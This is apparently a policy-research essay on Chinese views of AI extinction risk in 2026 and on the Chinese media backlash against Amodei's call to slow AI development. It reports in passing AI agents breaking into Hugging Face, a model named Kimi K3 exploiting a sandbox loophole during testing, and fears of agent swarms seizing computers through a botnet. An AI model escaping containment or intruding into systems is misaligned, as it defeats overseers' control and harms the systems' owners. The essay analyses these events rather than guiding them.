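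The fullest versions of "AI 2027" appeared where publishing them carried less risk. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, covered the race, the theft of AI models and even Taiwan, under a title that called the scenario science fiction. It had 24 views after almost two weeks. Liu Wei, who may not live in China, covered similar material on a personal blog but referred to China by a nickname. The main exception is the large Zhihu thread, which shows that self-censorship on large platforms is far from complete.

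### Warnings from Chinese scientists

Chinese readers also hear about the danger from Chinese scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of the most outspoken, mostly using Chinese-language sources, including speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Hardly anyone promoted these statements in English, so the scientists were probably not trying to impress foreigners.

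Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, warned about losing control of AI at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached their own, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was speaking about unreliable neural networks, and his immediate concern was deepfake fraud. On other occasions he has warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

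Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015 and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023. He later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, meaning that researchers should speed up work on defences rather than slow AI itself. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to improve as fast as capability. A reader who trusts these men could take the danger seriously without supporting a slowdown.

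Other warnings come from leading Chinese scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who has lectured the party's Politburo on AI, and several colleagues wrote that an AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless sufficient countermeasures were taken. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, describes their paper as an early sign of concern among influential scientists. In 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a paper with Western scientists warning of human extinction. The experts disagree about how soon the danger will come. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou urged researchers to shift their efforts towards safety without delay.

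Politics also limits what the scientists can say. They generally avoid contradicting the party, and officials may sometimes tell a prominent figure what to promote. But the scientists have considerable freedom on questions that the leadership has not settled. Sheehan adds that senior academics in China often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, because they sit on the government's advisory bodies. Their influence on the public is harder to judge because there are no audience figures comparable to Duff's, but they are some of the most authoritative voices that a Chinese person with a moderate interest in AI will hear.

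These scientists also follow the Western debate. Zhou presented his idea about safety and capability with a graph much like one recently published by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Some Western ideas therefore reach the public a second time through respected Chinese scientists. These scientists have no reason to present China as the enemy, so editors have less to remove.

### American warnings in the news

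State media gave more coverage to the warnings of September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI the right goals, agreed with him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years.

Huanqiu's website reported this on the evening of the 9th, Beijing time, relying on the American news site Axios. Guangming Online, the website of another party newspaper, reprinted it the next morning (Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The report included Hubinger's estimate and Axios's caution that the researchers did not regard AI as an imminent threat. It also mentioned critics who say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations.

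Commercial outlets went into more detail. Zimubang (字母榜), in *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026), translated all seven of Coxon's posts, including his suggestion of a temporary ban on making AI more capable. The tech outlet found the warning striking because it came from someone who had built models instead of studying their safety. Cailianshe (财联社), in *AI可能毁灭人类？* (2026), explained the term "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It listed estimates from 5% to over 90%, but said they were subjective and followed no standard method.

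The print edition of Huanqiu followed on 11 September with a longer article, *研究人员语出惊人，业内同僚加以论证，多位美国议员回应“AI失控”言论* (Liu 2026). Liu blamed unrestrained competition among American companies and described how members of Congress had responded. He did not discuss Chinese companies. Coxon had accused only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Liu did not have to distort Coxon's words to focus on American companies. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that the danger came from American recklessness. The coverage shows that state editors were willing to print predictions of human extinction, at least when Americans made them about American companies, but not that the government believed them.

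Liu also made Coxon's claim stronger. In Liu's version, the people building AI believe it will kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon wrote that they believe it "could", as quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The Chinese reports also used different words for alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match people's. Huanqiu's website and Zimubang used the usual technical term, *duiqi* (对齐). Liu used *jiaozhun* (校准), which normally means calibration. Cailianshe's translation of Hubinger's statement used *xietong* (协同), or coordination, so a reader could have thought that Hubinger was worried about getting AI systems to work together. The word for safety, *anquan* (安全), is ambiguous because it also means security and can refer to hacking or politically sensitive content.

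## Why many Chinese commentators doubt an AI catastrophe, and what others fear

Chinese commentators who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe usually give one of five reasons. They say the state could shut down a dangerous system, AI is still too weak, Chinese culture doesn't expect machines to rebel, American companies spread fear to make money, or falling behind would be worse. Most of the doubters named below are engineers, scholars and executives who spoke in September 2026, around the time of Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Other people in China do worry about AI, but more often about jobs, fraud and surveillance than about extinction.

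### Pulling the plug

In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Straits Times, Lily Kuo wrote from Beijing that the response there to a rogue AI could be to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". Kuo interviewed Afra Wang, a technology journalist from China who works in Silicon Valley. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua, Wang said the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity at once or take away a person's phone, and asked how anyone could persuade the party that something inside a computer is frightening. The government had already brought the internet under control, and during the pandemic it locked down cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people.

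Wang was explaining how the party might think, not playing down the danger herself. Some ordinary people have a milder version of this confidence. In *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times report from early 2026 carried by The Star, parents said they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit a harmful model.

Switching off an AI system works if the authorities notice it in time, can reach the computers it runs on, and can accept the consequences of shutting them down. A program in a single Chinese data centre might well meet all three conditions. But Beijing could not have switched off the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also has no control over copies of Chinese models abroad. Hsu writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that China has spent three years giving its models away to anyone who wants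 them.

Shutting down AI inside China is also becoming harder to do safely. Under its AI+ plan, the government wants AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Once hospitals, factories and power companies depend on AI, cutting it off could itself do serious harm. The authorities also don't always control how people use AI. In 2026 they issued several warnings about the security risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent, but thousands of people still queued outside tech company offices to have engineers install it on their phones, as the essay in Asterisk describes.

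Chinese leaders don't seem to rely entirely on being able to unplug AI. Xi told senior party officials in early 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control". In September the government released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

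### Too early to worry

The Azerbaijani news site Minval reports that Jie Cai, who has researched AI safety at Tsinghua University, told Kuo that people in China still think AI is at a very early stage and focus on making it more capable. Most people Cai knows in the industry ignore the warnings.

Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), the rotating chairman of Huawei, said American companies might have sensed risks that Chinese developers had not yet noticed, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported. He added that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" before they can "also feel the risks". Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, found this view common in the industry. Chinese engineers and safety specialists told her they knew about the existential risks of AI but saw loss of control as an American problem for now.

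Xu's argument is a reason to expect the danger later, not to dismiss it. If the risk grows with capability, Chinese companies will face it when they catch up with American ones, as they are trying to do. That may happen soon, since Chinese models are only months behind on tests of general ability, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

Some Chinese systems already misbehave. The American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model made by Moonshot AI of Beijing, exploited a loophole in its sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) during a cybersecurity test. DeepSeek warns in a recent paper, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke reports both cases and expects more, because Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents. Incidents of this kind set off the American debate, though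 neither case comes close to a catastrophe.

Loss of control may also look like an American problem partly because American companies disclose more. Only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, cited in NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, says Chinese journalists also face pressure to exaggerate what Chinese AI can do. Their editors presumably don't want stories about Chinese models failing safety tests.

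Other sceptics argue that today's AI is incapable of rebelling. In April 2023 the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily asked several academics about the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They said GPT-4 only did what people told it to and was nowhere near self-awareness, which they considered the crucial threshold. One compared human intelligence to the speed of light, a limit no computer could pass. Not everyone in the field agreed with them, since Huang Tiejun signed the letter.

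Edesess (2026) makes a similar argument in China Daily, in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*. He teaches in Hong Kong and wrote in English, so his article is weak evidence of mainland opinion, but it sets out the reasoning clearly. His main example is a Microsoft chatbot that told a New York Times reporter it loved him after he asked about its dark desires. The chatbot had learned which words usually follow such a question from its training data, which probably included romance novels. Edesess concludes that it did exactly what its makers designed it to do.

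This explains the declaration of love well, but a system can cause damage without feelings or self-awareness. Once a program that predicts text can also send commands to other computers, a bad prediction can result in a break-in. Edesess wrote in January 2026, six months before this happened with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

### Culture or politics?

Liang Fang, who works on AI safety at Concordia AI, gave Kuo a cultural explanation. Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity, in which people are part of nature. Everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see technology as a companion rather than a destructive force. On this view, Chinese readers find Frankenstein, in which the creature turns on its maker, rather foreign.

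The Chinese language may strengthen the effect. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* notes that the word for "artificial", *rengong* (人工), combines the characters for "person" and "work". It suggests something people have made, without the English word's hint of fakery. The "general" in "artificial general intelligence" is *tongyong* (通用), which suggests wide use more than an all-round mind. Li Mingjie, also of Concordia AI, told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese policymakers often think of AI as a general technology like electricity or the steam engine. People don't expect such technologies to rebel. Li compared safety measures to a car's brakes, which let the driver accelerate with more confidence.

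Ancient philosophy probably explains little of the disbelief. Chinese tradition has its own stories of nature as a threat, such as the myth of the archer Hou Yi, who shot down nine of the ten suns because they were scorching the earth. Zhang Bo and Andrew Yao share the sceptics' heritage but have warned about uncontrollable machines, while Donald Trump dismisses such warnings without sharing that heritage. People have high hopes for AI in Singapore, where most of the population is ethnically Chinese, but also in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, where most are not.

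The political explanation is that AI is a state priority and that openly doubting one is risky. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) gives several examples. Censors have removed articles whose writers called for access to foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later a planned national online ID system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, whose members smashed machines in 19th-century England.

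Yaqiu Wang adds that the government has crushed the independent groups that might turn private complaints into public pressure. China has no independent trade unions or digital rights organisations to campaign against AI. This is a convincing explanation of why China has no visible anti-AI movement.

Censorship is a less convincing explanation for doubts about extinction. The censored material concerned surveillance, car crashes, foreign tools and creative work, but in September 2026 party newspapers printed American predictions of human extinction. Someone in China who fears extinction can probably say so more safely than someone who objects to facial recognition, at least while the companies being blamed are American. The subject is still sensitive enough that one software entrepreneur would speak to Lin only anonymously. A chairman of Huawei could hardly call for Chinese AI to slow down,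 but Cai and the engineers Lin interviewed had little reason to pretend to have doubts.

The cultural explanation therefore adds little to the political one. Culture may affect the words and comparisons people use, and politics limits what they say about Chinese AI. But the sceptics' own arguments and their experience of technology explain their disbelief better than either.

### "Fear marketing"

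Chinese media have accused American AI companies of "fear marketing", or exaggerating the danger of AI to keep their lead in the market. This accusation often comes with the claim that the warnings are meant to hold China back, but it could be true even if that claim were false. A company that says its product could end humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is, which may attract investors. The accusation was easy to believe in September because the warnings came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus mentioned "existential" dangers.

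The prospectus is poor evidence of marketing, however, since companies describe risks in a prospectus largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. Many of the people who warned the public also had little to gain. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and was accusing two of his former employers. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times article that Cowhig quotes. Many of them presumably own shares in those companies, and such rules could lower the value of those shares.

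A motive to exaggerate also doesn't make a claim false. In 2022, Zhang Bo, who had no known stake in an American laboratory, warned about losing control of AI.

The companies keep building what they describe as potentially deadly, and this is harder to defend than their motives. An essay published by Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential. Its author suspects that countries now compete over how to define the risk. But someone who sincerely thinks AI could kill everyone may still build it, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. A Chinese reader can't easily tell this belief from a sales pitch. The charge of fear marketing is a good reason to discount chief executives' warnings, but not those of the employees or the Chinese scientists.

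### The last bus

In China, falling behind is a more familiar danger than extinction. Mao Zedong adapted Stalin's saying that those who fall behind get beaten. Every Chinese student learns how the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and lost wars to Europeans and the Japanese. Chinese AI engineers told Lin that they worried far more about catching up with American models than about losing control of AI.

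People also fear falling behind one another. Asterisk traces this to the 1990s, when China exposed its state companies to the market. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Meanwhile, the Pearl River Delta in the south was growing rich, and many people concluded that anyone who failed to adapt was lazy or incapable.

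The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush at each new opportunity because they fear it will be the last. In the early 2000s they rushed to learn English, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Lavender Au, a London writer who lives in Beijing, writes in the Guardian that she has seen advertisements for such courses warning that ordinary people have only two years to catch up.

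This fear can look like optimism outside the polls too. Someone who queues for OpenClaw may be excited about it, or may be afraid of losing their job to a colleague who already has it.

Some of the optimism is no doubt genuine. People who have seen technology improve their lives quickly have some reason to expect further improvement. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, most of the leading chatbots are free, and medical chatbots help people avoid queues at hospitals. Afra Wang has written that her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her apartment. National pride also plays a part. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in early 2026, a hashtag about overseas praise for it became a top trend on Chinese social media.

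Support for an AI slowdown could depend heavily on whether people are driven by hope or by fear of being left behind. Enthusiasts would lose something if AI arrived later, while the fearful might be relieved by a delay, provided nobody else could get ahead in the meantime. No known poll has asked Chinese respondents whether they would want such a slowdown.

The fear of falling behind is an incomplete argument about catastrophe, because China's position in the race would not protect the country if AI escaped human control everywhere. Putting speed first makes sense if catastrophe is very unlikely, or if one country's restraint would achieve nothing because others would carry on. The second is a serious argument, and many Americans make it about China.

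### What the worried side fears

Some of the clearest fears of losing control of AI appear on Zhihu. Duff quotes one comparison there to a car going over a cliff. Zhihu threads about "AI 2027" eventually reached nearly 200,000 views, though it is unknown how many readers were frightened.

Warnings involving Chinese scholars also spread. In April 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A Chinese commentary that appeared on several sites stressed the risk and Sanders's proposal for an international treaty like the Cold War's nuclear agreements.

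The agent incidents of 2026 appear to have worried Chinese officials more than Chinese engineers. Lin found that most of the AI community, including people who work on safety, did not share the American alarm in September. Anthropic's powerful model Mythos had already worried officials in Beijing, who issued guidelines and warnings about rogue agents. They also drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to prevent their models from creating malicious code. It is unclear how ordinary users of Weibo and Zhihu reacted to the break-in at Hugging Face, since nobody is known to have surveyed them or counted their posts.

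Officials who take AI risks seriously may be worried about threats other than extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI on 13 September 2026 that did not mention extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could destabilise society, followed by cyberattacks that steal sensitive information. Earlier that month, security researchers in California had supported the second concern by showing in a simulation how they could cause a major breach of WeChat. Its owner, Tencent, has since reduced the risk.

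Among the public, anxiety about work is much easier to find than fear of extinction. Youth unemployment is close to 17%. Au knows data analysts and software engineers who are waiting to be dismissed, and everyone she spoke to had a plan in case AI took their job. A photographer told her that a client had paid for one shoot and then used AI to change the models' clothes instead of paying for more. Au writes that people who lose work this way rarely blame the employer or the technology. Instead, they ask whether they did enough to improve their AI skills, which fits the last-bus mentality.

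Job losses are also a relatively safe subject to discuss. A Chinese court recently ruled that it was illegal for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken over his job, and people discussed the case widely. In January 2026 the state news agency announced that the government would soon publish a plan for dealing with AI's effects on employment. The critics also include members of the Chinese elite. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes some who worry about labour and safety but also suspect that AI is overhyped and won't produce the growth many expect.

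Anxiety about jobs could lead to tighter rules on AI without making anyone more afraid of a catastrophe. Someone who expects to lose a job to a chatbot has reason to want protection from dismissal, but no particular reason to want limits on the most capable models.

### The November dispute

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published an opinion article titled "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." A bilingual Chinese-English version followed three days later. According to a hostile reply in Global Times, the article says that Americans who worry about AI hesitate to slow down for fear that China will take the lead, and urges them to be patient because China too will panic and clamp down on its own companies.

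Global Times compared the article to a work of fiction. It said there was no freak-out in China "now or on the horizon" because Chinese policy already combined support for innovation with robust safety measures. It added that the American debate might lead to tighter limits on chip exports, which gave China more reason to develop its own chips. The reply was published in English and gives the official line, so it can't show how calm the Chinese public is.

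The present calm is consistent with both the Times article and the Global Times view, so it would take a serious incident to show which is right. The Times article would be right if the incident involved a Chinese model and Beijing then stopped companies from training or releasing their most capable systems, and gave loss of control as the reason. A legal duty to test whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons would be a smaller step in that direction. China already requires companies to register models before release, but as of September it did not require such tests. Global Times would be right if the incident led only to repairs, punishments and new guidelines while the AI+ plan continued as before.

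Some restrictions on AI would not prove that Beijing fears rogue machines. The authorities have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas access to Chinese models, but they could do that to protect a commercial or military advantage. Singer argues in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* that spreading AI through society could accelerate social unrest. Beijing could therefore also restrict AI because it fears protests over jobs.

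A lack of frightened posts would also be weak evidence for Global Times's view, because censors could have removed them. New laws and delayed model releases are harder to hide. The prediction needs a deadline, since readers could otherwise "just wait" forever. The end of 2027 would be reasonable, because the government wants AI in most of Chinese society by then, and a serious failure would be hard to ignore.

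## When American safety proposals are read as containment of China

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic head Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down and Washington to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese state media treated his call for a slowdown as cover for holding back China. Such demands do not always provoke a hostile reaction. Chinese tech media had received his January essay sympathetically, although it also contained demands against China.

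### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

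He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would let companies keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

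He proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and the machines that make them out of China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of another. Chinese critics also objected to his call for tighter security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, according to the Paraguayan outlet ABC Color (2026,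 *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU*).

| Request | Who would act | Direct effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | AI companies | None, unless Chinese companies join |
| Safety standards and limits on pace | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | More time to catch up |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Limits on its own companies, if it agrees |
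| Chip and equipment bans, action on smuggling and remote access | US government | Less computing power |
| Action on distillation | US government and AI companies | Less to learn from American models |
| Protection of model weights | AI companies | Less chance of stealing American models |

The restrictions on chips, distillation and model weights would hold China back even if no American company slowed down. Amodei put them in the same plan as a slowdown because he thinks the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend up to a year on safety before Chinese companies overtake them, and a wider lead would give them longer. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the plan would hold China back so that American companies could be more cautious.

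### Five days in September

The argument over distillation began before the essay appeared. The FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that a ministry spokesperson called distillation common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. The spokesperson also said China was willing to discuss AI with the United States.

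Amodei published his essay that Saturday, and the Global Times responded with an editorial on Sunday. The editorial's title accuses the American "tech right" of using a Cold War playbook against Chinese AI, according to the Spanish version in La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports the editorial's argument that Amodei's real aim was to slow China down, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from the global governance of AI. The editorial also accused him of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to ABC Color.

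The Global Times made a safety argument of its own, that excluding China from AI innovation would make loss of control of AI more likely. The claim that Amodei wanted to exclude China from governance is hard to reconcile with his call for global coordination. Under his plan, however, democratic countries could agree on the rules before China had a say.

The essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also appeared that Sunday. In it he accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, The Korea Times reported. Another version of the story, The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), dates his essay to Saturday. Either way, Chen had probably written most of it before he could have read Amodei's, so it is better evidence that a senior official already suspected American motives than that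 he was replying to Amodei.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a longer article published just after midnight on Monday, draws on interviews with three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called Amodei's position contradictory because he wanted China's cooperation as well as restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation rises, once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. The article also counts 12 mentions of China in the essay. The People's Daily's English site reran it the same day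 under the same title (People's Daily Online, 2026). Both versions were in English and mainly addressed foreigners.

The Chinese government's response was milder. At a press conference on Monday 14 September, a reporter asked about the essay, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes him more fully, and there he first says that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't mention Amodei or containment.

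Stan was almost certainly mistaken in reporting a harsher official response, in which the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan cites the Global Times, which wrote that the ministry had spoken days before the essay, about distillation. Nearly the same phrase appears in the ministry's statement of 9 September. The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from a newspaper, not a ministry. The foreign ministry is the only ministry known to have responded to the essay directly, and it did so because a reporter asked.

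By Wednesday 16 September the Global Times had extended the charge of containment to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who had rejected any moratorium on AI because it would let China get ahead. Experts told Qi that Johnson and Amodei both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company would actually slow down, and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, the charge is about the two Americans' shared wish to stay ahead rather than safety proposals in particular.

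### Did ordinary users follow state media?

It is unclear whether ordinary users reacted before state media did or took their view from its coverage. Global Times wrote that the essay had "sparked criticism in China", but the Chinese critics it named were the three experts its own reporters had interviewed. Their comments are little evidence of opinion on Weibo or Zhihu.

The editorial did reach a domestic audience, because it circulated on WeChat. It appeared within about a day of the essay, which left little time for anyone to react before it. Some Zhihu users could have done so, since many of those who discussed "AI 2027" seem to have read the English original. Most other people would have learned of the essay from Chinese coverage, after the hostile interpretation was available, so they more likely followed state media than led it.

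The dates and wording of posts would be the best evidence of whether the editorial influenced them. Someone who wrote about a "Cold War playbook" on Monday had probably seen the editorial, or a post by someone who had. A user who complained on Saturday night that Amodei wanted to cut off China's chips could have reached that view without it, because the dispute over export controls was already years old. Even a large number of hostile posts on Monday could reflect either the editorial or opinions users already held, and censors could have removed posts that defended Amodei.

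### Why the reaction differed from January's

Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", had already called for strict chip controls and named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the American blogger thezvi agreed with him about export controls but criticised an "aggressively adversarial framing". Chinese tech media still treated the essay respectfully. Most articles left out US–China competition, but Wallstreetcn's readers could see that Amodei wanted chip controls, so such demands are evidently not enough to cause a backlash.

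However, the evidence from January comes mostly from commercial tech outlets, while the evidence from September comes mostly from state media and the experts they chose. State media had paid the January essay little attention. Tech commentators may have been just as sympathetic to Amodei in September, in which case the main change was that state media decided to respond.

Several other things had changed by September, so comparing the two essays can't show which change mattered. In January, by thezvi's account, Amodei had essentially accepted that the race would continue, but in September he asked for a slower pace. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed the September essay. American agencies had just accused Chinese companies of distillation, and Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September.

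Just before Amodei's essay appeared, in the same week, party newspapers reported a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had suggested a temporary ban on making AI more capable. They did not treat it as a plot against China, although the summit was already approaching and the Commerce Ministry was already protesting about distillation. Neither was enough to make state media treat every American call for restraint as containment.

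The strong reaction seems to have come from a combination of concrete demands against China and timing that gave state media reason to take offence. The demands made in January came when state media had no such reason. Coxon's warning came when they did, but it is not known to have included such demands. This conclusion is tentative because Coxon was also useful to Chinese editors as a former employee accusing American companies, while Amodei was still running one of those companies.

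Of the events in September, the dispute over distillation is most clearly connected to the editorial. The Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power, and four days later the Global Times accused it of "monopolistic hegemony". The editorial writers could apply this official argument to Amodei, who was asking for the same crackdown. Anthropic was also a familiar opponent. That month the foreign ministry accused it of smearing China in a report on alleged China-linked activities, according to a headline the Global Times listed beside Qi's article.

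Endorsement by other executives probably mattered less, since the newspaper's specific complaints were about Amodei's own demands. But it did make his proposal look like an industry position, which may be why the editorial attacked the "tech right" in general.

Before the summit, Beijing may have wanted to show that it would not accept restrictions in the name of safety, but it also had reason to keep the atmosphere friendly, which fits Guo's mild answer. Attacking a businessman would have served both aims, since Trump had rejected the businessman's call for a slowdown that same weekend. Two weeks later the leaders agreed on an AI dialogue, so the editorial did not stop the talks.

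If users did turn against the essay, a signal from state media could explain why, but not why state media turned against it first. Chinese media's reaction to a letter that Amodei published on 27 July would help explain that. In the letter, he asked for chip bans and action on distillation, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Portuguese-language report that mentions no request for a slower pace. If Chinese media were as angry about the letter as about the essay, the slowdown proposal was probably not what offended them.

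### Is the suspicion reasonable?

Amodei's own words give the suspicion a good deal of support. Global Times quotes his forecast that the measures, if carried out well, would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He told the broadcaster CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In May 2026 Anthropic had already argued that tighter controls on computing power and action against distillation could give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028.

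Amodei's case for these measures also did not depend on a slowdown. In the July letter he wrote that chips could help the party achieve permanent military superiority or carry out severe repression. He argued that China makes too few chips to build better models than America's, and that distillation lets it partly get around the chip bans. These are arguments for keeping a rival weak, though the letter also warned that open-source models from any country could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks.

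A slowdown could favour the leader even if it applied equally to everyone. If Chinese companies were six months behind and both countries worked at half speed, the Chinese companies would need a year to reach where American ones are today. Chip controls would add to that delay. Qi also notes that the 2026 Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. A proposal to slow down when a rival has nearly caught up is bound to look convenient, although this one also came soon after the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei gives as one of his reasons.

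The commercial motive that Xiao Qian described is also plausible, and some Western critics suspect it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Before its share sale, the company told investors it could compete for a $30 trillion market. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks, for example, how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination.

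Events since September further support the suspicion. Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy", and in November his Commerce Department moved against Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. This is close to the crackdown on remote access that Amodei had requested, though there is no evidence that he caused it. Chinese officials who expected Washington to adopt the restrictions and ignore the proposed slowdown were largely right. The main exception is that a voluntary White House accord with AI companies has encouraged the use of outside evaluators.

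None of this shows that Amodei was insincere about safety. Someone can fear both that AI will escape human control and what a dictatorship would do with the most powerful AI. Such a person would think a wider American lead makes it safe to slow down. The editorial's weakest point is its claim of a "hidden agenda", because Amodei stated both aims publicly under his own name and the Global Times was quoting him directly.

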